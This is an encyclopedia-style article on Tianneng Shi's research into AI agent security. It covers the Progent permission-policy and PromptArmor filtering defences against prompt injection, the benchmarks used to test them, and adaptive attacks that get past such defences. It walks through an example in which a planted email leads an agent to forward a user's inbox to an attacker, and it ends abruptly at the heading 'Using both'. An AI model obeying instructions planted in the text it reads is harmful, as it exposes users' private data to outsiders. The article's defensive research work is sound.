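# Tianneng Shi on the security of AI agents and AI's effect on cybersecurity

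## Tianneng Shi's research and the problem of prompt injection

Tianneng Shi is a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Shi's recent work concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a file store or a command line. These tools let an agent do far more than a chatbot, but anyone who gains control of the agent can use them too. A stranger may be able to gain control just by sending an email, because an agent that reads the email may act on instructions hidden in it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Shi is lead author of two defences against it, Progent and PromptArmor. Shi also co-authored CyberGym, which measures how well agents reproduce known software flaws, and a 2025 paper on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

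### Career and publications

Shi has published from Berkeley since at least 2022, regularly with Dawn Song, who is at the same university. Shi has also repeatedly written security papers with Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara and with Zhun Wang and Jingxuan He of Berkeley.

Shi's early work was on software for training and running models, not on agents. *UniFed* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) is a common platform for federated learning, in which several parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. It lets a user run any of eleven existing open-source programs, which have different settings and output formats, from one kind of configuration file. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), on which Shi is the third author, aims to lower the cost of running large models by spreading a model over idle graphics cards in different places. On slow network links, it had 6.7 to 12.6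 times the throughput of existing serving software. Both projects changed the software around a model rather than the model itself, as Progent also does.

In 2025 Shi's research turned mainly to agents and the safety and security of language models. The CSAuthors bibliography page *Tianneng Shi* has one entry for 2022, none for the next two years and twelve for 2025, most of them on these subjects. Progent and the paper on attackers and defenders date from April 2025, AgentFuzzer from May, CyberGym from June and PromptArmor from July. AgentFuzzer automatically searches for prompt injections that work, so Shi was helping to build attacks in the same months as defences.

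Shi is the first-listed author on two of the four main papers. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which has seven authors, proposes strict limits on an agent's tool calls, which are requests to run a named tool with given arguments. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which has sixteen authors, proposes a second language model that cleans text before the agent reads it. Shi is listed second, after Zhun Wang, on the benchmark paper *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), and a footnote marks the two as equal contributors. Shi is third of six authors on *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), whose equal first authors are Wenbo Guo and Yujin Potter.

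A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is the code change that removes it. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw, proving it exists; it may be as small as a malformed file of a few bytes. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Usually, someone discovers a vulnerability and produces a proof of concept, and then the maintainers write a patch. CyberGym mainly tests the second step, producing the proof of concept. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., June 2026) extended the test to all three steps, using 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. Shi and Robin Rheem are its equal first authors, and Shi is its corresponding author.

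Shi had a smaller role in two other benchmarks of 2026. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which lists Shi as eighth author, tests agents on more than 700 tasks in building, monitoring and repairing Java and Go software. In the January results, the best agent completed about 52% of the build and configuration tasks but only 14% of the tasks that involved writing new tests. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is again about attacks on agents. Shi is its eleventh author and one of eleven core contributors.

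### How planted text takes over an agent

In the Progent paper, Shi and colleagues describe an agent as a loop. The user's request is the first observation, o₀. At step i, the agent A takes the previous observation and produces an action, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). If the action is a tool call, the environment E (the mail server, the bank, the file system) runs it and returns a new observation, oᵢ = E(cᵢ), which feeds the next step. The loop ends when the agent produces a final answer or reaches a step limit. Earlier steps can influence later ones, so a sentence the agent reads at step 3 may still affect its action at step 5.

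Their example shows how an attack enters this loop. A user asks the agent to do whatever is listed in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The agent fetches the email, which contains a request to post a summary of the user's recent mail to Slack. The agent looks up the user's Slack name and then reads the twenty latest messages. An attacker wrote one of them and included an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary the user wanted, so the user may never notice the forwarding.

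In the PromptArmor paper, Shi and colleagues divide a prompt into an instruction, which sets the task, and a data sample, which the model is to process. An agent's designer has this division in mind, but the model receives both parts as text, and nothing in the text enforces the boundary. The model may therefore follow an attacker's line in the data instead of ignoring it. Marking outside data with delimiters helped little in their tests, where attacks still succeeded in 51.5% of cases, compared with 54.5% with no defence.

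The to-do list makes the problem harder because it is also outside data that contains instructions, but the user wants the agent to follow them. A rule telling the agent to disregard every instruction in an email would stop the theft but also make the task impossible. The agent has to distinguish the two emails by the user's intention, which it must infer from one short request.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which someone, usually the user, tries to get a model past its safety training, typically to obtain an answer it would otherwise refuse. In prompt injection the user is the victim, and the planted request may be ordinary. An assistant should forward mail when its owner asks, for example, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has little reason to refuse a planted request to forward mail.

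Progent and PromptArmor share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The user is honest and the user's request is trustworthy. The attacker can write whatever the agent later retrieves, such as emails, web pages or transaction records, but cannot alter the model or its system prompt, the standing instructions from the agent's developer. In the notation of the loop, o₀ is trustworthy and every later observation may contain an attack.

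*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by several of Shi's regular co-authors (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes this kind of outside attacker as the most constrained but also highly realistic. The assumption is modest, since anyone can send an email but few people can tamper with a commercial model. It excludes models with a backdoor from training, and users who turn an agent against other people. Tool descriptions, the short texts that tell an agent what each tool does, are a less clear case. The PromptArmor paper counts them among the untrusted sources, but the formal model in the Progent paper covers only what comes back from the environment. This omission matters in practice because Chen and colleagues found that instructions planted in tools, or in the add-on "skills" that some agents load, succeeded more often than those planted in the environment.

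### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Both defence papers use the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and legitimate user tasks: 16 in banking, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in a workspace of email, calendar and files. Each setting also has injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending out private data. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same setting, and the original release had 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs, so percentages from different papers may be based on different numbers of test cases.

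The attacker's text goes into marked places where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the money was moved or the message was sent. This avoids the errors a language model could make in judging the result.

Such a test measures both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, and utility, which is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report utility both with and without an attack under way. The two measures need to be read together, because an agent that did nothing would be perfectly secure. In the PromptArmor experiments, an older defence called Tool Filter reduced the attack success rate to 0.8%, but it also made the agent much less useful, lowering utility under attack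 from 64% with no defence to 19%.

The counting rules also vary between papers by Shi and colleagues. Progent reports an attack success rate of 39.9% for an undefended agent running on GPT-4o, while PromptArmor reports 54.5% on the same benchmark for one running on GPT-4.1. PromptArmor also pools four standard attacks and counts an attacker's goal as reached if any of them works, which raises the rate. It is therefore safer to compare results with and without a defense within one paper than to compare results between the two.

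Shi has co-written papers on both sides of a continuing dispute over how realistic AgentDojo is. The two defence papers of 2025 call the benchmark state-of-the-art. A year later Chen and colleagues, including Shi, called it static and said it merely adds malicious instructions to the end of tool outputs. The second criticism looks overstated, since *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes injections placed inside realistic content, in environments whose state changes as the agent acts. The complaint that the attacks are weak has more merit. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves described the attacks in *AgentDojo* as relatively simple, and a defence that stops a few stock phrases may fail against an attacker who rewrites the message after each refusal.

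Newer tests with more inventive attackers show that prompt injection is still a problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is only about 3% of attempts, but an attacker can keep trying with little effort. Chen and colleagues built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and had an automated attacker refine its approach after each failure. Attacks succeeded in about 25% of cases even against Claude Code, the most robust agent they tested. This rate is higher partly because their benchmark consists of attacks already tuned on a stand-in agent, while the competition counted every failed attempt.

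Prompt injection has also caused damage outside simulations. Kim and colleagues list incidents in which it exposed private code repositories on GitHub, and others in which attackers used web-browsing agents to get into people's bank accounts.

### Two kinds of defence

A model-level defence relies on a model's judgement. It either trains the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions or uses a model to filter what the agent reads.

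A system-level defence is ordinary code outside the model that limits what the agent can do. It blocks a forbidden tool call regardless of what the model has read.

Text that fools an agent's language model may also fool the model guarding it. Fixed limits avoid that problem, but someone or something has to decide in advance which tool calls a task needs. That is hard when, as in the to-do list example, the agent learns what the task involves only by reading its mail. Chen and colleagues found that protective instructions in an agent's own prompt helped somewhat but did not stop sophisticated attacks, and they called for external guardrails or controls on execution. PromptArmor is such a guardrail, and Progent controls execution.

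## Progent: limiting what an agent is allowed to do

Progent applies an old rule of computer security to AI agents. The rule, called least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. An agent that pays a bill needs to read the bill and send one payment. It does not need to change the account password, so a planted instruction to change it should fail even if the agent's model tries to follow it.

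In Progent, a language model works out the permissions for each request, and ordinary code enforces them and checks any later changes.

### The rules and the check on each call

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern. A rule for a banking agent might allow `send_money` when the recipient is one specific account and the amount is below 100.

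Each rule also has a fallback, which replaces a blocked call. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. Shi and colleagues mostly used the error message, which contains the reason for the block, the user's request and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. If the conditions of a forbid rule hold, Progent runs the fallback. Otherwise it checks the allow rules and lets the call through if one matches. If no rule matches, it blocks the call, so the agent can't use a tool that no rule mentions. This check doesn't use a language model.

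### The planted message, step by step

Progent uses five successive policies, P₁ to P₅, in the earlier example of the to-do list, the Slack summary and the planted request to forward the inbox.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes P₁. None of this input comes from the attacker. The request mentions only the to-do email, so P₁ leaves out tools needed for the work that email describes. After the agent reads the email, the model proposes P₂, which adds them. P₂ allows calls that P₁ blocked, so it needs approval.

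The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, alice, and P₃ restricts Slack messages to alice. This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once. Next the agent reads the twenty latest emails, including the planted one. P₄ allows the same calls as P₃. When the agent tries to forward the inbox, Progent blocks the `send_email` call and returns the error message. The agent continues and posts the summary to alice under P₅, which also allows the same calls.

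Each update takes two queries to a language model. The first is to check whether the latest tool call could make an update necessary. It includes the call but not its result, so an attacker's text cannot influence the answer. If the answer is yes, the second query includes the result and requests a new policy. The result may contain the attacker's text, so Progent treats the new policy as untrusted and compares it with the old one.

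### How the solver compares two policies

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Otherwise it is an expansion.

Suppose the current policy lets the agent message {alice, bob}. Changing this set to {alice} narrows the policy, while changing it to {alice, eve} expands it, because the agent can now message eve. Counting permissions would not reveal the expansion, since the old and new sets both have two members.

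Comparing short lists is easy, but a condition such as "any address ending in the company's domain" covers too many values to test one by one. Progent therefore turns the question into logic. A policy allows a call with arguments v when no forbid rule's conditions hold for v and at least one allow rule's conditions do. Write this statement as Φ_P(v). P′ is a narrowing if, for every tool,

∀v: Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v).

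Progent passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether logical formulas about numbers, text and similar data can be true. In effect, the solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. If one exists, the proposal goes to an approver, which the user can set to accept everything, refuse everything, follow rules for particular tools or ask a person.

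### What the guarantee covers

Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink or stay the same but never grow:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

This holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the updates. But the first policy may still be wrong. If it lets the agent send money to anyone, an attacker could get the update model to restrict the recipients to {eve}, and the solver would accept the change as a narrowing because eve was already an allowed recipient.

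Even a policy as tight as the task permits can allow harm. A user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file has to let it pay the account named there, and an attacker may have changed the account number. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope. The rules also apply to one call at a time, so a rule that permits a payment of 90 also permits ten such payments.

*Sapien* (2026), which presents a rival policy system, evaluates policies under the worst-case assumption that a hijacked agent can make any call its policy permits. Plain lists of allowed tools blocked 83% to 87% of AgentDojo attacks, while rules that also limited arguments and tracked earlier calls blocked 93% to 95%. Progent falls between these two designs because it limits arguments but doesn't track earlier calls.

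Progent also supports generic policies, which people write by hand and keep fixed for every task. For example, a hospital could forbid its agent to delete the patient database. Progent applies these rules first, and the task's own policy cannot allow a call that they explicitly forbid. Shi and colleagues express this as A(P_generic, P) ⊆ A(P_generic), but this is stronger than what their algorithm guarantees. A call that no generic rule mentions is outside A(P_generic), yet the task's policy can still allow it.

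### What the experiments measured

In the main experiments, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules brought the rate to 0%, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

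ASB is a small test of a system that manages permissions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that ASB tasks average three tools and one step, compared with about twenty tools and three to four steps in AgentDojo.

Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by setting the approver to accept every expansion. Progent therefore adopts the new policy whatever the solver finds, so the headline figures do not test monotonic confinement. The 1.0% shows how well GPT-4o writes policies, even with an attacker's text in its context.

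When Progent used its first policy without updating it, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so the first policy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. A simpler method also prevents many of the attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published logs for a GPT-4o agent on 76 tasks. Having a model pick the relevant tools in advance, with no limits on their arguments, cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5% without reducing utility. The same method, Tool Filter, sharply lowered utility in the PromptArmor experiments, so its effect on utility seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

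Updates reduced the attack success rate further even when the approver accepted everything, probably because most of them tightened the policy. Only 6% expanded it. Refusing all expansions gave a slightly lower attack success rate than accepting them all, and refusing is the automatic setting in which the guarantee has some effect. The share of expansions may be low because of the benchmark, AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, which is when it would need new permissions.

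Attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer has strong security awareness, never gives the agent unrestricted access to a tool such as `send_money`, and rejects any expansion that adds a malicious address. Such a reviewer would stop most attacks by definition. Real users may not recognise a malicious address, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who face many approval requests grow tired of checking them.

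Shi and colleagues also excluded from all their experiments two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, which try to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could falsify them, and that even a person could not tell. This is a reasonable limit on what Progent claims to do, but users do ask agents to choose hotels, and the published rates do not include this risk.

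The Progent paper also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Two used text intended to make the model that updates the policy grant the permissions the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, which Shi co-wrote and which automatically searches for effective injections. All three raised the attack success rate only slightly, even though the approver accepted every expansion of permissions. Narisetty and colleagues put the resulting rates at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

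### From the 2025 version to the 2026 revision

The April 2025 version, subtitled "Programmable Privilege Control for LLM Agents", focused on the policy language. It argued mainly that agents in medicine, banking and office work need different rules, so developers need a flexible way to write them. Language models could write and update policies for individual tasks, with the user's confirmation. On AgentDojo, a mixture of hand-written and model-written policies cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. On ASB, model-written policies alone cut it from 70.3% to 7.3%.

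The 2026 revision keeps the language but focuses on the solver's comparison of old and new policies, which monotonic confinement depends on. It also narrows the 2025 version's threat model by excluding an attacker who adds a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit.

In March 2026, Villa, Kohno and colleagues objected in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that policies in Progent's 2025 design are prone to error, that updates may loosen the limits, and that Progent does not protect the agent's text output. The revision answers the second objection best, because an update can now loosen the limits only if the approver agrees. A user who sets the approver to accept everything gives up that protection.

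The first objection still stands because the solver compares a policy with the previous one and cannot check whether either matches what the user meant. Shi and colleagues concede that an ambiguous request or a wrongly approved policy expansion can leave the agent with too many permissions.

Research on other systems suggests that such errors are common. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well a language model turns written access rules into code in one attempt. For rules meant to deny access, 62.5% of the results were wrong, typically because the code contained no active deny rule. Progent is less exposed to that mistake because it blocks whatever no rule allows. In the same test, 60% of the policies that should have depended on ownership, such as access only for a record's owner, lacked that condition. Progent's default blocking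 does not protect against this error, because an allow rule with a missing condition lets through calls that the user never intended.

Shi and colleagues accept the third objection as a limit of the design. If a planted email makes the agent write a false summary, the agent makes no forbidden tool call, so Progent has nothing to block. They also note that when Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program that relays the agent's calls, it cannot protect the agent's built-in tools. *SoK* (2026), a survey from September, lists the same weaknesses.

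### Use and tests by other groups

Developers can add Progent to an agent with a few lines of code, or users can run it as a proxy without changing the agent. Shi and colleagues tried it with LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which are toolkits for building agents, and with OpenHands, a finished agent product. Attacks succeeded around 1% of the time with each. The visible uptake outside the team is in research. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), for instance, uses a Progent-style rule to show how to limit an agent's file access to one folder.

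Several other groups have tested Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that 24 of AgentDojo's 629 original attacks (3.8%) succeeded against Progent. The 629 include the two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues left out. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe builds similar security tools, tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested it with five agent models on AgentDojo and two on the harder AgentDyn tasks. The table gives results for standard attacks, first without Progent and then with it.

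| Test | Agent model | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% → 8.2% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% → 0.0% | 70.2% → 63.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% (under attack) |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 15.2% | 46.7% → 6.7% |
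| Ma and colleagues, AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0% → 7.1% | 36.7% → 1.7% |

Researchers outside Berkeley also found that Progent improves security, though attacks succeeded more often than the original 1.0% wherever the agent was vulnerable without it. The benefit held under adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker that succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini, slightly less often than the standard attack. They tuned it against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one they tested, so a better-prepared attacker might do better. The adaptive attack by Narisetty and colleagues succeeded in 2.6% of cases, though they caution that it may have been weak.

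Progent has larger drawbacks than the original experiments suggest. Narisetty and colleagues counted about 15 times as many language-model calls per task with Progent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted nearly all the standard attacks, Progent lowered utility by seven points and barely improved security.

With Progent, the agent became nearly useless on AgentDyn. The benchmark's 60 tasks average seven steps and 33 tools, and the agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds along the way. Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark and three of whom also co-wrote the *AutoDojo* paper, attribute this to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for so many tools.

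The same trade-off appears in requests like the to-do list, where the user names no action and leaves the agent to do whatever the text says. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 79.2% of these AgentDojo cases without a defence and 8.3% with Progent. Protection was weaker with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where 5 of 24 such attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues attribute the generally low rates to the policies, which for many of these tasks allowed only tools that read data. Such policies stop the agent from forwarding the inbox, but also from posting the summary to Slack.

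## PromptArmor and the choice between filtering text and restricting actions

Progent lets an agent read a planted email and then blocks the tool calls it triggers. PromptArmor tries to delete the planted text before the agent reads it. When this works, it protects the agent's written answers as well as its tool calls, whereas Progent protects only the tool calls. But PromptArmor relies on a language model to find the planted text, so it has no guarantee like Progent's.

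### From tool result to cleaned text

PromptArmor uses a language model with no special training, which Shi and colleagues call the guardrail model. It can be the same model that runs the agent. Whenever a tool returns text, such as the twenty emails in the earlier example, PromptArmor uses the guardrail model to check whether the text contains an injection. If the model detects none, the text goes to the agent unchanged. Otherwise, the model copies out the injected passage and ordinary code deletes it from the original text.

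The copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so an exact search would miss it. PromptArmor instead builds a fuzzy search pattern from the copy's words, allowing any characters between them. This pattern could also delete legitimate text that lies between matching words.

After the deletion, the agent still has the other nineteen emails and can post the summary the user wanted. Some older detectors abort the whole task when they find an injection, which would let an attacker stop the agent's work just by planting an obvious one.

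### Why a model that falls for an attack can still detect it

GPT-4.1 is easy to hijack when it runs an agent, but as a guardrail it missed only 0.13% of the contaminated tool results in AgentDojo. An agent reads an email to act on it, while a guardrail only has to judge whether the email contains instructions that don't belong there. Shi and colleagues argue that injections can be recognized by their command-like wording or harmful aim. When an injection has neither, the guardrail can still detect it by checking whether it matches the user's request.

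Earlier researchers had concluded that prompting an off-the-shelf model was not enough to detect injections. Shi and colleagues attribute this to weaker models and careless prompts, and their tests with GPT-3.5 support this explanation. GPT-3.5 could not define "prompt injection", and it missed 60% of contaminated results. When they added a definition written by GPT-4.1, it missed 16%.

They also checked whether GPT-4.1 did well because it had seen AgentDojo in training. They gave it the beginning of each sample and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% were similar enough to count as memorised.

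The guardrail is still vulnerable to prompt injection because it also reads the attacker's text. An attacker who knows about it can write an injection aimed at both the guardrail and the agent's model.

### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4.1 and varied the guardrail model.

| Guardrail model | Clean results flagged | Injected results missed | Utility under attack | Attack success |
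|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% |
| GPT-3.5, no definition | 0.06% | 60.24% | 70.07% | 34.50% |
| GPT-3.5, with definition | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% |

The stronger guardrails almost eliminated successful attacks and raised utility, because the agent went on with the user's task instead of the attacker's. The definition made GPT-3.5, a weak guardrail, catch far more attacks but also flag about one in nine clean results, and utility fell below the level with no defence.

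Model size also mattered in tests with the open Qwen3 models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of the contaminated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 27% without reasoning and 16% with it. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors with or without reasoning, so a good guardrail does not have to be one of the largest models.

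Even low error rates add up in long tasks. At GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate of 0.56%, an agent that reads 100 clean tool results per task would have at least one wrongly flagged in about 43% of tasks, if the errors were independent. The experiments did not measure utility without an attack, where the effect of false alarms would be clearest.

PromptArmor's 0.00% does not make it better than Progent, which had 1.0%, because the two papers used different agent models and counted attacks differently.

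### When outside text contains useful instructions

AgentDojo is also a favourable test for a filter. Li and colleagues point out that its simulated emails and web pages contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds. Real outside text often contains instructions the agent needs, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The same instruction may be trustworthy in a shop's own interface but suspicious in a customer review.

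Li and colleagues found that two other filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility to almost nothing on their AgentDyn benchmark, where every task includes at least one helpful instruction. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested PromptArmor with a GPT-4o agent on the same benchmark. Attack success fell from 40% to 1%, but utility also fell, from 56% to 6%. Li and colleagues expected PromptArmor to preserve more utility because it removes only the injected passage, but it presumably also deleted instructions the agent needed. They also found a sharp drop in utility with Progent, because accurate policies are hard to write for so many tools.

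PromptArmor also did worse on AgentDojo in the tests by Geng and colleagues than in the original paper. Attack success fell from 42% to 6%, but utility fell from 52% to 38% instead of rising. Geng and colleagues ran PromptArmor at its default settings, so it is unclear which guardrail model they used. Their result looks more like the original paper's result for GPT-3.5 than its result for GPT-4.1.

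### Attackers who adapt

Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, the tool from the Progent tests, to test PromptArmor against adaptive attacks. AgentVigil, which first appeared as AgentFuzzer, generates many variants of an injection and builds on the ones that work. The researchers first ran it on undefended agents, and the five best attacks it found achieved 70.48% of the attacker's goals without a defence and none with PromptArmor. When they ran it on agents protected by PromptArmor, the five best attacks achieved 0.34% of the goals against those agents.

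The second set of attacks achieved only 36.99% of their goals on undefended agents, about half as many as the first. So AgentVigil didn't find a way past the guardrail, and the attacks it did find were not especially strong. This could mean that PromptArmor is robust or that the search was too weak. Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that much stronger attackers than AgentVigil exist. Their tool succeeded in 52.4% of cases on undefended agents, while the best of four earlier tools, including AgentVigil, succeeded in 23.1% with the same budget.

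Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make a similar criticism in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), citing PromptArmor among defences that their developers tested with generic attack algorithms instead of attacks designed for the specific defence. This is partly unfair, since AgentVigil learned from its failures against PromptArmor, although nobody had designed it to exploit the way PromptArmor works.

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, but not PromptArmor. The original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success near zero, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Their success rate was above 90% against three of the four filters they tested and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. MELON, which shares several authors with PromptArmor, let through 3.18% of attacks in the PromptArmor experiments. Using a different agent model, Nasr and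 colleagues got past MELON in 76% of cases, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

These results do not transfer directly to PromptArmor. At least three of the four filters were small classifiers, which have much less information about language and the user's task than GPT-4.1 does. The attacker could also see each filter's confidence score, which real attackers usually can't.

Two later studies did test PromptArmor, using text tasks such as answering questions about a document. The attacker tried to corrupt the answer, for example by adding a phishing link or a fake error message. Geng and colleagues found that simple attacks succeeded in 50% of cases with PromptArmor and 56% without it. Their adaptive attack succeeded in 92% of cases with it and 99% without. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, used a stronger attacker. It succeeded on 92% of single attempts and in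 practically every case when given ten attempts, the same rates as with no defence.

These studies come from the same group at Pennsylvania State University and share test data, so they are not independent. In both, the researchers attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, and Yin and colleagues describe the guardrail only as "an external LLM". PromptArmor's performance depends heavily on the guardrail, so it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the method. Yin and colleagues also attacked agents on AgentDojo, but without PromptArmor as a defense.

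PromptArmor has therefore failed badly on text tasks with an unidentified guardrail. None of these three studies tested a strong adaptive attack on an agent protected by a capable guardrail, so the evidence for that case is still the 0.34% figure from AgentVigil.

### The case for limits in code

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that no filter of this kind can be a foundation for security. Conventional systems rely on components that behave the same way every time, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions still allows 1%, which an attacker can look for. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

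In practice attempts are not independent, so retrying may help less than this. Against a filter called DataFilter, the attacker built by Yin and colleagues succeeded on 49% of single attempts and in 71% of cases within ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been above 99%. Some cases evidently resist repeated attacks, but an attacker who can write to thousands of users only needs the attack to work on some of them.

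Progent is one of several designs that enforce limits in code. Another is CaMeL, whose lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text. For a request to pay a bill, the program would read the bill and then send the money. An interpreter runs these steps and tracks where each piece of data goes. Text in the bill can supply a value, such as an amount, but cannot add a step.

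FIDES, by Manuel Costa and colleagues, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and the labels follow the data as the agent uses it. A rule could then stop the agent from using a value from an untrusted web page in a payment, or from sending a confidential file to an outside address.

Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two approaches by testing one adaptive attack against several defences on AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 33.4% of cases against DataFilter and 28.0% against PIGuard, which both filter text, and in 7.7% against Progent, which restricts the agent's actions in code. This supports restricting actions, although neither filter uses a large general-purpose model, as PromptArmor can.

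*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion about the simpler problem of keeping a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each answer before the user saw it prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. But code can detect a known secret much more easily than a tool call that the user would not want.

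### What those limits cost

The main difficulty in restricting actions is deciding what to allow. Christodorescu and colleagues, who favour limits in code, give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project. The agent only needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by now the agent has read text that an attacker may have written. They call for policy languages that let software analyse how a new policy changes the agent's permissions. Progent does this with its policy language and solver.

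CaMeL avoids the problem by fixing the plan in advance. This works for paying a bill but not for the to-do list, where the agent learns the steps only by reading the email. Li and colleagues report that CaMeL nearly eliminates successful attacks on AgentDojo while keeping utility high, but loses much of that utility on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. In the Progent paper, Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and that FIDES needs someone to label data sources beforehand. Progent is easier to install, but it may need a person to approve new permissions.

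Yin and colleagues raise a different objection, that policies of this kind apply only where an agent acts through well-defined tools. Such policies don't protect a program that summarises documents or answers questions, where the harm is in the text itself and a filter might prevent it.

This disagreement is partly about which errors matter. A wrong sentence in a summary may be tolerable if it is rare and someone can correct it. A payment to a thief or the theft of an inbox may be impossible to reverse, which justifies strictly limiting the agent's actions even if that makes it somewhat less useful. Better models would not clearly settle the disagreement, because Shi and colleagues expect PromptArmor to improve as general-purpose models improve, and Ma and colleagues expect the same of their automated attacker, which also runs on a language model.

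### Using both

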